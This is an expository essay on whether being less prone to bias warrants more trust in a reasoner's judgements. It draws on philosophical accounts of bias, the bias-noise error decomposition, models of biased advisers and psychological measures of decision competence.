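# Bias susceptibility as a criterion for trusting a reasoner's judgements

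## What the criterion claims and what counts as bias

Bias occurs when something that should make no difference, such as the wording of a question or a dislike of the person asking it, pushes a reasoner's judgements in a consistent direction. Some reasoners are more prone to bias than others, and people commonly treat being less prone to it as a reason for confidence in a reasoner's judgements. They want a judge with no stake in the case and a referee from neither team's country. Some go further and conclude that a machine without bias would judge moral questions better than a human does. The subject belongs partly to psychology, which has catalogued many biases, and partly to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief.

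Suppose Ruth has to decide whether her father, who can no longer speak for himself, should have an operation that may give him two more years but involves a long and painful recovery. She has time to call only one of two friends, Arden and Birch, who are doctors with the same training and experience and who both know her father well. Over the years she has noticed that Arden favours an operation when he hears that ninety patients in a hundred survive it, but opposes it when he hears that ten in a hundred die. Birch gives the same answer to both descriptions. Psychologists call it a framing effect when someone's answer changes only because the same choice is described differently.

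Ruth will probably ring Birch, and at least three different beliefs could explain that choice. The most modest is the *comparative claim* that, all else equal, the less bias-prone of two reasoners warrants more confidence. It does no more than rank Birch above Arden, and only because the two are otherwise equal. If Arden were a heart surgeon and Birch a dermatologist, Ruth could not use the claim to decide whom to ring.

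The stricter *necessity claim* is that one can trust a reasoner's moral judgement only if the reasoner is free of bias. If that is true, Ruth should not ring Arden even if she can't reach Birch. She should probably not ring Birch either, since giving the same answer when a question is reworded rules out only one bias. The *sufficiency claim* is the converse, that one can trust a reasoner's moral judgement if the reasoner is free of bias. If that is true and Birch is free of bias, Ruth can trust Birch's judgement without checking anything else.

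The comparative claim entails neither the sufficiency claim nor the necessity claim. Birch may be only the better of two poor advisers, like a doctor who recommends surgery to everybody however the question is worded. Or both friends may be good advisers. If Arden is right nine times in ten on questions of this kind, it would be a waste to ignore him when he is the only one available. What an argument for machine judges can establish depends on which claim it uses. If the machine is less biased than we are, the comparative claim implies only that it deserves more confidence than a human who equals it in every other respect, and there may be no such human. Trusting the machine outright requires the sufficiency claim. The companion argument, that no human should decide because all humans are biased, requires the necessity claim.

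### Bias, noise, susceptibility and reliability

Bias, in the sense used here, is a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, while noise is random scatter in judgements, with no consistent direction. A kitchen scale that always reads fifty grams too heavy is biased, and one that unpredictably reads up to fifty grams too heavy or too light is noisy. The word's history fits this definition. In the introduction to *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly traces it to the English game of lawn bowls, where "bias" meant a ball's built-in pull to one side. Makers weighted one side of each ball, usually with lead, so that it curved in a fixed direction as it rolled.

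Bias susceptibility is a disposition, like fragility. A glass can be fragile for years without breaking, and Arden can be susceptible to framing even during a week when he encounters none. Susceptibility differs from reliability, which is the share of a reasoner's judgements on a kind of question that are correct. If most of Arden's cases are so clear that wording wouldn't change his judgement, his susceptibility may cause very few errors. Birch could be unaffected by wording and still often be wrong, through ignorance or noise.

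All of these definitions except that of noise require a standard. The standard for the scale is the true weight, but people disagree about what the standard for a moral judgement is, and some doubt that there is one.

### Biased people and biased judgements

A person, a single judgement or the process behind it can be biased without the others being biased. When Arden sees a table that shows survivors and deaths side by side, his weakness doesn't affect his verdict, so he makes an unbiased judgement despite being prone to bias. Conversely, a juror with no leaning can make the same mistake as a prejudiced juror. The prejudiced juror counts as biased because of a disposition to keep making it.

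Whether someone counts as biased can also depend on their role. A review of the book in the online journal Public Discourse retells the example of Frieda, who saw the defendant commit the crime. Being sure of his guilt does not make her a biased witness, but she would be a biased judge in the same case if she were sure of it before the trial opened.

The same review describes a pollster who interviews a thousand people in one small Californian city and treats them as a sample of the United States. This process is biased, but its result will still be correct if the city happens to mirror the whole country, so a correct answer does not prove that the process behind it was unbiased. Conversely, a properly random sample can by bad luck contain far too many pensioners. The psychologist Joseph Cesario had argued that research on bias merely catches people using information that they have learnt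 to be accurate on average. *Accuracy in social judgment does not exclude the potential for bias*, a reply by Freeman, Johnson and Stroessner, uses statistical simulations and empirical work to argue that bias regularly accompanies even responses that are accurate in this probabilistic sense. A reasoner can therefore be biased and still have a good record.

A whole can likewise differ in bias from its parts. In an adversarial trial each lawyer argues for only one side, and according to Public Discourse this makes the court more likely to reach an unbiased verdict. Kelly also allows that a whole can be biased when none of its parts is, and in *Bias Defended* (2024) he still holds that such emergent biases are possible. Anyone comparing two advisers for bias therefore has to say whether they are comparing committees or their members, and people or particular answers. The comparative claim is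 about dispositions, so it bears on a single answer only through what the disposition makes likely.

### Kelly's account and three referees

Kelly defines bias as a "systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" and calls the theory he builds on this definition the norm-theoretic account. Accidental errors are not systematic, so a criminal court that occasionally convicts an innocent person because a witness misremembered or a document went missing is not biased, as long as its errors form no pattern. The norm must also be genuine, rather than a mere custom or a statistical average. A driver who turns down every booking from black women departs from a genuine moral norm, but nobody would call a driver biased for working only at night, even though most drivers don't.

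Kelly also distinguishes two senses of "biased". Calling a person or a belief biased in the *pejorative* sense is a criticism. Calling a coin biased in the *non-pejorative* sense only means that it lands heads more often than a fair coin would. A person can be biased in the pejorative sense without being to blame for the biased act. Public Discourse gives the example of a basketball referee whose family will die unless he fixes the deciding game of the finals. His calls will be biased, but both morality and reason require him to make them.

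Less dramatic cases of refereeing show where the account works and where it has difficulty. When a player with the ball collides with a defender, the referee has to decide who committed the foul. If the defender was already in position, it is a "charge" by the attacker. If the defender slid sideways into the attacker's path, it is a "block" by the defender. Suppose that three referees each get twenty of every hundred calls wrong.

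The partisan referee likes the Blues, and all twenty of his errors hurt the Reds. Anyone would call him biased. The erratic referee sometimes calls a charge and sometimes a block in the same situation, for both teams and with no pattern. He is incompetent, but his errors are noise, and Kelly is right not to count him as biased. The muddled referee has learnt the rule wrongly. He calls a charge whenever a defender slides across, and he does this to both teams equally often. His departure from the rules of basketball is systematic, so he is biased by Kelly's definition, though most people would call him only incompetent.

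All three referees are right eighty per cent of the time, so knowing that a referee is biased reveals little about how many mistakes he makes. The muddled referee also shows that systematic error and partiality are different, though they usually occur together. In *Varieties of Bias*, a survey of philosophical theories of bias, Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) reports that, for Kelly, good and bad biases have in common that they violate a presumed norm of symmetry, roughly the demand to treat like cases alike. The partisan referee violates this norm every time he favours the Blues. The muddled referee treats the two teams alike but treats attackers and defenders differently, since all his mistakes go against the player with the ball. A coach whose team relies on driving at the basket might well call that a bias against attacking play. Whether the muddled referee looks partial therefore depends on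 which cases we compare.

If the teams swapped shirts and the same collisions happened again, the partisan referee's calls would change. The muddled referee would make the same mistakes as before, so he would pass a test for partiality. He resembles Kelly's "unbiased jerk", who treats everybody equally badly.

### Objections to the account

Like the muddled referee, many people depart from a standard of correctness in a systematic way, yet hardly anyone would call them biased. Someone who always forgets to carry in long division gets systematically wrong answers. So does someone who regularly infers "it rained" from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Johnson adds the example of a speaker who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle".

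Kelly grants that these cases have some force, but replies that he never meant to give necessary and sufficient conditions for the word "bias". He offers what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an explication, a sharper concept that replaces a rough everyday one. An explication keeps what is theoretically important and may depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases. The reply is partly fair, since any definition that covers coins, newspapers and prejudiced judges will fit some cases badly. But errors in logic are a large part of what goes wrong in reasoning, so it is a stretch to call them marginal. They also don't fit the non-pejorative sense of "bias" that applies to the coin, because we criticise people for invalid arguments.

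Another worry is which norms are genuine. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were following the evidence they had. They were unbiased in this belief if the norm is to fit belief to evidence, but they departed systematically from the norm if it is truth. In a talk, *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly defended the view that a person can count as biased because of their social environment even though all their internal processes work impeccably, and that rationality can sometimes require a person to be biased in the pejorative sense. If he is right about the environment, establishing that a reasoner is unbiased requires examining where its information came from as well as its reasoning.

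Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects to the distinction between pejorative and non-pejorative senses of "bias". He notes that Kelly's book uses the distinction both to protect its account from counterexamples and to support a new reply to the sceptic who doubts that we know anything of an external world. In that reply, Kelly grants that we are biased against the sceptic's hypotheses but maintains that we still know them to be false. Berker argues that the distinction fails for both purposes, and he doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that not every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse, and he retains the idea of biased knowledge.

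The dispute about coins affects what "an unbiased machine" could mean. Johnson and Louise Antony are leading defenders of a rival theory, the functional account, on which bias is neutral in itself. On this account, evidence almost always fits more than one conclusion, and a bias is whatever leads a system to favour one of them. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, which is why shaded circles on a flat page look like bumps and hollows. Computer scientists have used the word in this way since the 1980s, when Tom Mitchell argued that a learning program needs an "inductive bias", some assumption beyond its data, before it can predict anything new. In that sense, an unbiased machine judge could learn nothing and would be useless. The argument for machine judges must therefore be about bias in the pejorative sense, which is the only sense there is if Berker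 is right.

The functional account also has trouble with familiar cases. Kelly objects in *In Defense of Bias* that many standard examples of bias are not best understood as choices that the evidence leaves open. In confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports one's existing view, the evidence may settle the matter and the biased person disregards it. Johnson concedes that such cases look odd on her account, and suggests that the habits behind them may have evolved from capacities for dealing with incomplete evidence. The comparative claim should use the pejorative notion of bias, which covers patterned error as well as partiality, as the example of the muddled referee shows.

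### Prejudice, reliance and trust

"Bias" also covers two partly overlapping research subjects, cognitive biases and social prejudices. Cognitive biases, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in the 1970s, are systematic errors that come from mental shortcuts, such as judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Gerd Gigerenzer has long countered that such shortcuts often do as well as slower methods. Social prejudices concern groups of people. Johnson imagines three evaluators who each reject Mary, a woman applying to study mathematics: a man who has written books on women's supposedly inferior logic, an evaluator who believes in equality but finds that Mary somehow does not seem suitable, and a program trained on the records of past successful students. A reasoner could resist every known framing effect and still turn Mary down. A claim that a reasoner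 is "less biased" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which biases were counted.

Trust also needs to be distinguished from reliance. We rely on a judgement when we act on it because it is probably correct, as we rely on a clock. Trust in the stronger sense also involves expecting good will or commitment from the judge, so a judge who fails us may have betrayed us, not just disappointed us as a stopped clock would. Evidence about bias bears most directly on reliance. If Birch gives the same answer however the question is worded, Ruth has some reason to expect a sound answer from him, but she has learnt much less about whether he cares what happens to her father.

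## When less bias means fewer errors

The comparative claim follows from a short piece of arithmetic, which is easiest to see when the judgement is a number. Suppose Ruth asks her friends how many weeks patients like her father take, on average, to recover from the operation. Any answer she gets is the sum of three things:

judgement = truth + *b* + *e*

Here *b* is the doctor's bias, the amount by which his answers are too high or too low on average. The noise, *e*, varies from one answer to the next and averages zero. Its standard deviation, *s*, measures how widely the answers scatter. If the noise follows a bell curve, about two thirds of his answers lie within *s* of their average.

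The error in an answer is *b* + *e*. Statisticians usually square errors, so that answers that are too high can't cancel answers that are too low, and so that a big mistake counts for much more than a small one. Squaring gives *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². Over many answers the middle term averages zero, because *e* does, and *e*² averages *s*². That leaves

expected squared error = *b*² + *s*²

If two doctors have the same noise *s*, the one whose bias *b* is nearer zero has the smaller expected error. This is the comparative claim with "all else equal" narrowed to "equally noisy". Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation is "completely trivial" yet extremely important, because it makes noise as big a problem as bias. The equation applies only when there is a true answer, which moral questions may lack.

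Because bias is squared in the expected squared error, each further reduction in bias helps less. Reducing a bias from four weeks to three lowers the expected squared error by 7 (16 − 9), but reducing it from one week to zero lowers it by only 1. A reasoner with a slight bias is therefore nearly as good as one with none, and other differences between them can easily matter more.

### When one reasoner is noisier

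Suppose Arden's answers are two weeks too long on average but vary little, so that *b* = 2 and *s* = 1. Birch's answers have no bias but vary widely, so that *b* = 0 and *s* = 3. Arden's expected squared error is 4 + 1 = 5, and Birch's is 0 + 9 = 9. By this measure Ruth should ask Arden, despite his bias. The comparative claim doesn't apply here because all else is not equal.

The choice also depends on which mistakes matter to Ruth. If the noise follows a bell curve, Arden comes within three weeks of the truth 84 per cent of the time and Birch only 68 per cent. But if Ruth needs a figure that is right to within a week, Birch gives her one 26 per cent of the time and Arden only 16 per cent, because Arden's answers cluster around the wrong number. The unbiased doctor can thus be more reliable even where the biased one has the lower squared error. If both doctors had the same bell-shaped noise,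 the less biased one would do better by either measure.

People easily overlook noise when they compare advisers. Kahneman points out that we can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman, whereas noise appears only across many judgements. In his interview with Nesterak, he describes a company whose underwriters assessed the same insurance cases. Executives expected the assessments to vary by about 10 per cent, but they varied by about 55 per cent. Kahneman suspects that noise is often a worse source of error than bias. But most of the noise he means is disagreement between people, so the underwriters' results show how much an assessment depends on who makes it, not how erratic any one underwriter is.

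### Simple rules and small samples

The method that keeps Birch free of bias may also make him noisier than Arden. Suppose Birch averages the recovery times of similar patients he has treated, and individual recovery times have a standard deviation of six weeks. The average for *n* patients then has a standard deviation of 6/√*n* weeks, or three weeks if he has treated four. Arden uses a rule of thumb from his student days. It gives a figure two weeks too long for these patients, but the figure hardly depends on which patients he has treated.

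With four patients to go on, Birch has an expected squared error of 9, compared with Arden's 5. With thirty-six, Birch's *s* and his expected squared error both fall to 1, while Arden's error is still 5. Their errors are equal at about seven patients. Arden's biased rule is therefore more accurate only when Birch's unbiased method has few patients to draw on.

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that minds face this trade-off whenever they generalise from limited experience, and that a mind that uses simple, biased rules can predict better than an unbiased one. They write the error as bias squared plus variance plus noise. Variance is the error that comes from a method's sensitivity to the particular sample it learnt from, which corresponds to *s*² in Birch's case. Noise is random variation in the observations.

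They illustrate the argument with an invented town whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They drew samples of thirty noisy readings and fitted curves of varying flexibility to them. Straight lines and quadratic curves are biased here, because they can't match the shape of a cubic whatever the sample. Curves of degree three or higher are unbiased, but the most flexible ones also fitted the noise in the thirty readings and so predicted new readings badly. The quadratic curve, though biased, predicted better than an unbiased curve of degree ten. The cubic curve, which is unbiased, predicted best. A little bias can therefore be better than a lot of flexibility, but a method with neither fault is better still if one knows enough to choose it.

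Their best-known evidence concerns take-the-best, a rule for guessing, for example, which of two cities has more inhabitants. Someone who follows the rule considers clues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league, in order of how often each has pointed to the right answer. They stop at the first clue that differs between the two cities and choose the city it favours. Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared the rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, across twenty data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best predicted new cases better, using 2.4 clues on average compared with 7.7 for regression. When the researchers asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do five to ten percentage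 points worse than regression.

It is less clear that bias explains take-the-best's accuracy. When Gigerenzer and Brighton separated bias from variance in two artificial settings, the rule had no bias in either. It beat a more elaborate version of itself in one setting and lost to it in the other, and variance explained nearly all of the difference both times. They say that the rule succeeds by keeping variance low, and that this approach can fail. Ridge regression, a statistical method they also mention, is a clearer example of useful bias. It deliberately shrinks the weights it gives to the clues, which introduces bias but often reduces variance by more than enough to compensate.

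Sample size matters too. An earlier study had found that neural networks and other complex methods overtook take-the-best on the city problem once they had enough examples. Brighton objected that the study tested the methods partly on the cases they had learnt from. When he tested them only on new cases, take-the-best stayed ahead at every sample size. But that result covers only one kind of problem, and a rule that ignores information can't keep its advantage everywhere, as Birch's thirty-six patients show.

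The argument also applies only to biases that reduce noise. Arden's rule of thumb makes his answers steadier because it keeps him from reading too much into a handful of patients. His susceptibility to wording just makes his answers depend on one more irrelevant factor. A judge whose sentences depend on whether he likes the defendant's face has the same problem.

### Discounting a known bias

A constant bias does little harm to someone who knows about it. If Ruth has learnt that Arden's answers run two weeks too long, she can subtract two weeks, and the expected squared error falls from 5 to 1. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describe a team at a shooting arcade whose shots all land in the same area away from the bull's-eye. The team is so consistent that the three writers would bet on its next shot landing there too, and someone who can predict a miss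 can correct for it.

*Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers a similar situation, in which a decision-maker who knows little about an event asks an expert how probable it is. An expert is well calibrated if, for instance, seventy per cent of the events he calls seventy per cent likely happen. The paper questions whether the decision-maker needs to care about calibration, and suggests that it can't usefully be defined without reference to her. If she knows that events he calls eighty per cent likely happen sixty per cent of the time, she can read his "eighty" as "sixty" and lose nothing.

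Discounting a bias requires knowing roughly how large it is. If Arden overestimates by two weeks on average, but Ruth thinks the bias is five weeks and subtracts five, she is left with an average underestimate of three weeks, and the expected squared error doubles from 5 to 10. Any correction of less than four weeks would reduce the expected squared error, while a larger one would increase it.

It also requires the bias to be steady, and framing effects are not steady. Suppose Arden's answer is on average two weeks too long when he has heard how many patients die, and correct on average when he has heard how many survive. If Ruth can't find out which he heard, and both are equally likely, the best she can do is subtract the average bias of one week. His corrected answer is then, on average, one week too high in half the cases and one week too low in the rest. This adds 1 to the expected squared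 error of 1 from his noise, for a total of 2, twice what it was when his bias was constant.

Bias susceptibility therefore differs from a constant tilt, because part of its effect behaves like noise, which no fixed correction can remove. The remaining error is greatest when the bias affects half the cases. If Arden heard about deaths in only one case in ten, the best fixed correction would leave an extra error of 0.36. Ruth would do better to find out which description he had heard, or to give him both.

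### Biases that cancel each other

Most reasoners have several biases, and *b* is their sum. Suppose a physiotherapist mostly sees patients who are struggling, which adds three weeks to her estimates of recovery time, and likes to encourage families, which subtracts three weeks. The two biases cancel, so *b* = 0. A training course that removed only her optimism would raise *b*² from 0 to 9.

This makes "less bias-prone" ambiguous. After the course, the physiotherapist has fewer biases, but her answers are further from the truth. The formula supports the comparative claim only if we compare reasoners by their net bias on the questions we want to ask them, and most lists of biases don't measure that.

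But biases that cancel in one setting may not cancel in another. If the physiotherapist moved to a ward where she saw every patient, she would lose her first bias but keep her wish to encourage families, and her answers would become three weeks too short. A colleague with no biases would have the same record in the old job and a better one in the new job. When biases point in the same direction, removing one reduces error substantially. Two biases of +3 make *b*² = 36, and removing either reduces it to 9.

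### What a partisan's verdict is worth

Ruth can't correct a yes or a no by subtracting two weeks. If an adviser gives only a verdict, she has to ask how often he would give it if it were true and how often if it were false. Suppose she wants to know whether it would be permissible to refuse the operation on her father's behalf, and she initially thinks both answers equally likely. Her uncle Dale leans towards "permissible", giving that answer in 95 per cent of cases where the choice is permissible but also in 50 per cent of cases where it is wrong. Her neighbour Ellis has no leaning and is right 70 per cent of the time, whether the choice is permissible or wrong.

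Imagine two hundred such questions, half about permissible choices and half about wrong ones. Dale says "wrong" about 5 of the permissible choices and 50 of the wrong ones, so he is right in 50 of those 55 cases, or about 91 per cent. Ellis's "wrong" verdicts are right only 70 per cent of the time. But Dale's "permissible" verdicts are less reliable than Ellis's. He says "permissible" about 95 permissible choices and 50 wrong ones, so these verdicts are right only about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for Ellis.

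Dale is slightly more accurate than Ellis. He judges 145 of the two hundred choices correctly, and Ellis judges 140 correctly. But even if Ellis were as accurate as Dale, his "wrong" would raise the probability to only 72.5 per cent. Because of Dale's bias, his verdict against his own leaning is more informative to Ruth than any verdict Ellis could give her.

In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) modelled how a rational decision-maker uses imperfect advice. He found that, under certain reasonable circumstances, she should engage in "selective exposure", which means consulting sources that lean her own way. Psychologists usually regard this habit as a failing. Calvert's result does not assume that biased advice is cheaper or that she values it for its own sake.

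Changing Ruth's starting point shows why. Suppose she is already 80 per cent confident that refusing the operation is permissible, and will hear one adviser and then act on whichever answer seems more likely. Suppose also that a cousin, Frost, could advise her, and that he leans as far towards "wrong" as Dale does towards "permissible". The table gives the probability that refusing is wrong once an adviser has called it wrong.

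| Adviser | If Ruth starts at 50% | If Ruth starts at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dale, who leans towards "permissible" | 91% | 71% |
| Ellis, who is neutral | 70% | 37% |
| Frost, who leans towards "wrong" | 66% | 32% |

In the right-hand column, only Dale can change Ruth's decision. If Ellis or Frost objects, she will still think refusal is probably permissible, so she gains nothing by asking them. If she follows Dale, she will be right in 86 cases out of a hundred, compared with 80 if she asks nobody. Ellis's objection could change her decision only if he were right more than 80 per cent of the time. This assumes she considers wrongly refusing the operation and wrongly agreeing to it equally bad. If wrongly refusing were much worse, a 37 per cent chance of being wrong might be enough to stop her from refusing, and Ellis would be worth asking.

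Myers (1998) applies Calvert's model to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns a leader of the harm a policy would do, which a neutral adviser can't do. For example, if a general who has supported every previous intervention opposes a new one, the president has a strong reason not to proceed.

Voters seem to discount partisan advice. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspaper endorsements in American presidential elections and found that an endorsement of the Democrat moved fewer voters when it came from a left-leaning paper than when it came from a neutral or right-leaning one. Likewise, an endorsement of the Republican moved fewer voters when it came from a right-leaning paper. According to Brown University (2011), the researchers used data on individuals' voting intentions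 and the papers they read before the elections of 2000 and 2004. In 2000, the New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News's endorsement of George W. Bush each persuaded less than one per cent of the paper's readers to switch. The largest effects came from surprising endorsements in the Chicago Sun-Times and the Denver Post. The study shows that readers take a paper's leaning into account, but not that they discount its endorsements by the right amount.

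### When advisers have aims of their own

Dale's leaning affects his verdicts, but he says what he thinks. An adviser who wants a particular outcome may instead choose his words to bring it about. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends Calvert's model to such advisers. In the extended model, a policymaker gains *p* + *ε* if she carries out a project and nothing if she doesn't. Here *p* is her leaning towards the project, and *ε* is a benefit or cost that only the adviser knows and that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*t* and *t*. The adviser would gain *a* + *ε* from the project, where *a* is his leaning, and he recommends it whenever that sum is positive.

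When *p* = 4 and *t* = 10, a policymaker without an adviser goes ahead and gains 4 on average. Her average gain rises to 4.5 with a neutral adviser (*a* = 0) and to 4.9 with the best adviser, whose leaning equals her own (*a* = 4). If an adviser's leaning is below −2, she ignores his objections, because he objects so readily that she still expects to gain from the project. Letterie and Swank add that a policymaker who also has to persuade a sceptical parliament should choose an adviser whose leaning is closer to parliament's, although she will then learn somewhat less herself.

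This result supports biased moral advice less than it may appear to. The policymaker's leaning represents what she wants, so an adviser who shares it judges the project as she would if she knew the facts, and is unbiased by her standards. Someone who wants to know what is right can't reason this way, because her own wishes may be misleading her. If Ruth is inclined to refuse the operation because she dreads months of nursing, a brother who dreads them too will give her advice that suits her but may be wrong.

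Advisers may also worry about looking biased. *Political Correctness* models a decision-maker who thinks her adviser may be secretly partisan, and an honest adviser who knows this. He has a reason to say whatever a partisan would not say, even if it is false. If he cares enough about his reputation, his advice conveys no information. Dale's "wrong" is informative only if he isn't saying it to prove that he is fair-minded.

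A decision-maker cannot simply consult everyone and adjust for each adviser's bias. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyses a leader who can consult an aligned adviser who knows less, a more biased one who knows more, or both. If the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may have to stop consulting the aligned one, because the better-informed adviser will tell the truth only if he is the sole adviser. If his bias grows further, the leader replaces him.

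### Several judges

Ruth might also ask several doctors how long recovery takes and average their answers. If *n* doctors have the same bias and their noise is independent, the average has an expected squared error of *b*² + *s*²/*n*. Adding doctors reduces the noise in the average, because one doctor's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate, but it doesn't reduce the bias that every answer contains.

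Asking more doctors can reverse the ranking of Arden and Birch. One doctor like Arden has an error of 5, compared with 9 for one like Birch. With two doctors of either kind, the error is 4.5. With ten, it is 4.1 for the Ardens and 0.9 for the Birches. A shared bias therefore matters more as the number of judges grows, and it remains in full when a single AI model advises many people. Asking more doctors also helps less if their noise is not independent, for example because they have all looked at the same blurred scan.

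If the doctors' biases differ, the panel's bias is their average. Take two doctors with biases of +3 and −3, each with *s* = 1. Either doctor alone has an expected squared error of 10, but their average has an expected squared error of 0.5, the same as the average of two unbiased doctors with the same noise. An adversarial trial relies on the same effect, but the biases cancel fully only if they balance. Adding a third doctor with a bias of +3 and the same *s* would raise the panel's bias to 1 and its expected squared error to about 1.33.

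Differences in bias between judges are also part of what Kahneman calls noise. Suppose one judge regularly gives burglars a year more than the average and another gives them a year less. Each judge is biased, but across the whole court the difference between them is noise, because a burglar's sentence depends partly on which judge he happens to get.

A plain average gives every doctor equal weight, so it can be less accurate than the best doctor alone if some are much better than others. Suppose two unbiased doctors have *s* = 1 and *s* = 3. Their plain average has an expected squared error of 2.5, compared with 1 for the better doctor. If Ruth gives the better doctor nine tenths of the weight, the error falls to 0.9, and any weight between eight tenths and one improves on asking that doctor alone. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* examines what happens when people misjudge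 how much better one adviser is than another. Weighting still did better than both plain averaging and choosing one adviser over a sizeable range of differences in ability and of misjudgements. But weights can't remove a bias that all the advisers share. If every doctor's answer is two weeks too long on average, any weighted average of their answers will be too.

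## How to tell which of two reasoners is less biased

Ruth can choose between Arden and Birch because she has watched both answer questions for years. If she had to choose between two doctors she had never met, she would need another way to tell which was less biased. She could test them, ask them, or go by what other people say about them.

### How psychologists score susceptibility

Psychologists usually compare people's susceptibility to bias by giving them a battery of short reasoning tasks. They score how far the answers depart from the rules of logic or probability, or whether the answers agree with each other.

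Some tests of bias need only one question. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) asked Hungarian speakers, most of them students, to imagine managing the finances of a property firm. The firm's broker makes a profit on 60 per cent of deals in the long run but has just failed nine times in a row. Participants had to say whether the chance of success on the tenth deal was 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent. The researchers counted 60 as correct and any higher figure as the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of failures makes a success more likely. Only about a third of participants answered correctly. But the question is less clear-cut than it looks, because a broker who succeeds 60 per cent of the time would fail nine given deals in a row only about once in 3,800 tries. A sensible manager might suspect that the broker had become worse at the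 job and put the chance below 60 per cent, which was not an option.

Other biases appear only when one compares two answers. Adult Decision-Making Competence (A-DMC), a widely used battery for adults, includes an item about a pesticide that threatens 1,200 endangered animals. UBC Sauder's online guide to the battery, *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, gives the wording. Option A will save 600 animals for certain. Option B has a 75 per cent chance of saving 800 and a 25 per cent chance of saving none. Respondents rate their preference from 1 (definitely A) to 6 (definitely B). Elsewhere in the battery they face the same choice described in terms of losses. Under A, 600 animals will die for certain. B has a 75 per cent chance that 400 will die and a 25 per cent chance that all 1,200 will.

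The two versions describe the same outcomes, since saving 800 of the 1,200 animals means losing 400. The options also save the same number on average, because 75 per cent of 800 is 600. Either preference is reasonable, so the only mistake this item can reveal is a change of preference between versions. Suppose Arden answers 2 when he reads about animals saved and 5 when he reads about animals lost, while Birch answers 5 both times. Arden's ratings differ by 3 and Birch's by 0.

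The full task has fourteen such pairs. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues score the task as one minus the average size of the difference between the two ratings in a pair (*Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, 2018). If Arden's ratings differ by 3 on seven pairs and agree on the other seven, his average difference is 1.5 and his score is −0.5. If Birch never changes his rating within a pair, he scores 1, the highest possible score.

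This score doesn't separate bias from noise, because it ignores the direction of the change. Someone who chose every rating by rolling a die would have an average difference of about 1.94 and a score of about −0.94. That is worse than Arden's score, even though a die is no more likely to favour gambles when the question mentions losses. To find out whether Arden is biased rather than erratic, a tester has to check whether his answers usually move in the same direction.

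Researchers can also give each version of a question to a different group. Suppose 70 per cent of the people who read about animals saved prefer the certain option, but only 40 per cent of those who read about animals lost do. If the groups are otherwise alike, the wording would change the answers of at least 30 per cent of people. But nobody has answered both versions, so the result doesn't show who those people are. This is how psychologists usually study hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one would have predicted it. Such experiments can show that a bias is common, but not which of two people has more of it.

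Giving both versions to the same person solves that problem, but people may notice that they are answering the same question twice and make their answers match. Aczel and colleagues report that framing effects are consistently less common when each person sees both versions, and some researchers wait a week between the two. Even then, a high score may partly reflect a good memory or a wish to look consistent, neither of which would help a doctor who hears only one description of an operation.

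Some scoring rules count opposite errors as the same bias. In one published task, Lori has won three times in a row on a slot machine that pays out about one time in ten, and respondents say whether her chance of winning next time is better than, worse than or equal to one in ten. "Worse" is the gambler's fallacy, but "better" is closer to a belief in lucky streaks. As Aczel and colleagues point out, both answers score zero, so the score doesn't distinguish people who make one error from people who make the other.

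### One trait or many

If susceptibility to bias were a single trait, Ruth could test a doctor on a few puzzles and expect the result to hold for other questions. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007), in *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, found some support for a single trait. They gave seven tasks to people from diverse backgrounds, and those who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, so they combined the results into a single A-DMC score. They later dropped one unreliable task. The remaining six test resistance to framing, willingness to ignore money already spent (sunk costs), how well confidence matches accuracy, consistency in judging risks, ability to apply a stated decision rule, and knowledge of what one's peers find acceptable.

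Parker and colleagues followed up this work with young Americans in a long study of drug use. They gave a youth version of the battery to people aged 19 and the adult version to 214 people aged 30, and 146 of those 214 had taken both. A statistical model with one underlying factor fitted the scores well at each age, but the average correlation between two A-DMC tasks was only .15. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency.

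Ruth wants to rank two people, so she can convert the correlation *r* between two tasks into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who does better on one task also does better on the other. If the scores follow bell curves, that chance is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians. For a correlation of .15, it is about 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

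The total score is more stable over time than its parts. Its correlation between the ages of 19 and 30 was .50, or .33 after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. The correlation was .17 for resistance to framing alone and about zero for the match between confidence and accuracy. Similarly, a decathlon score can identify good all-round athletes year after year even if good shot-putters are only slightly more likely than anyone else to be good runners.

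Other researchers have found no single trait of susceptibility to bias. Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, gave 243 undergraduates new tests of seven biases, including overconfidence, hindsight bias and the sunk cost effect. They found two factors but doubted that these were robust. Most of what each test reliably measured was specific to that test, and they concluded that a one-factor model of rational behaviour is not plausible. The bias scores also correlated below .25 with measures of intelligence and thinking style.

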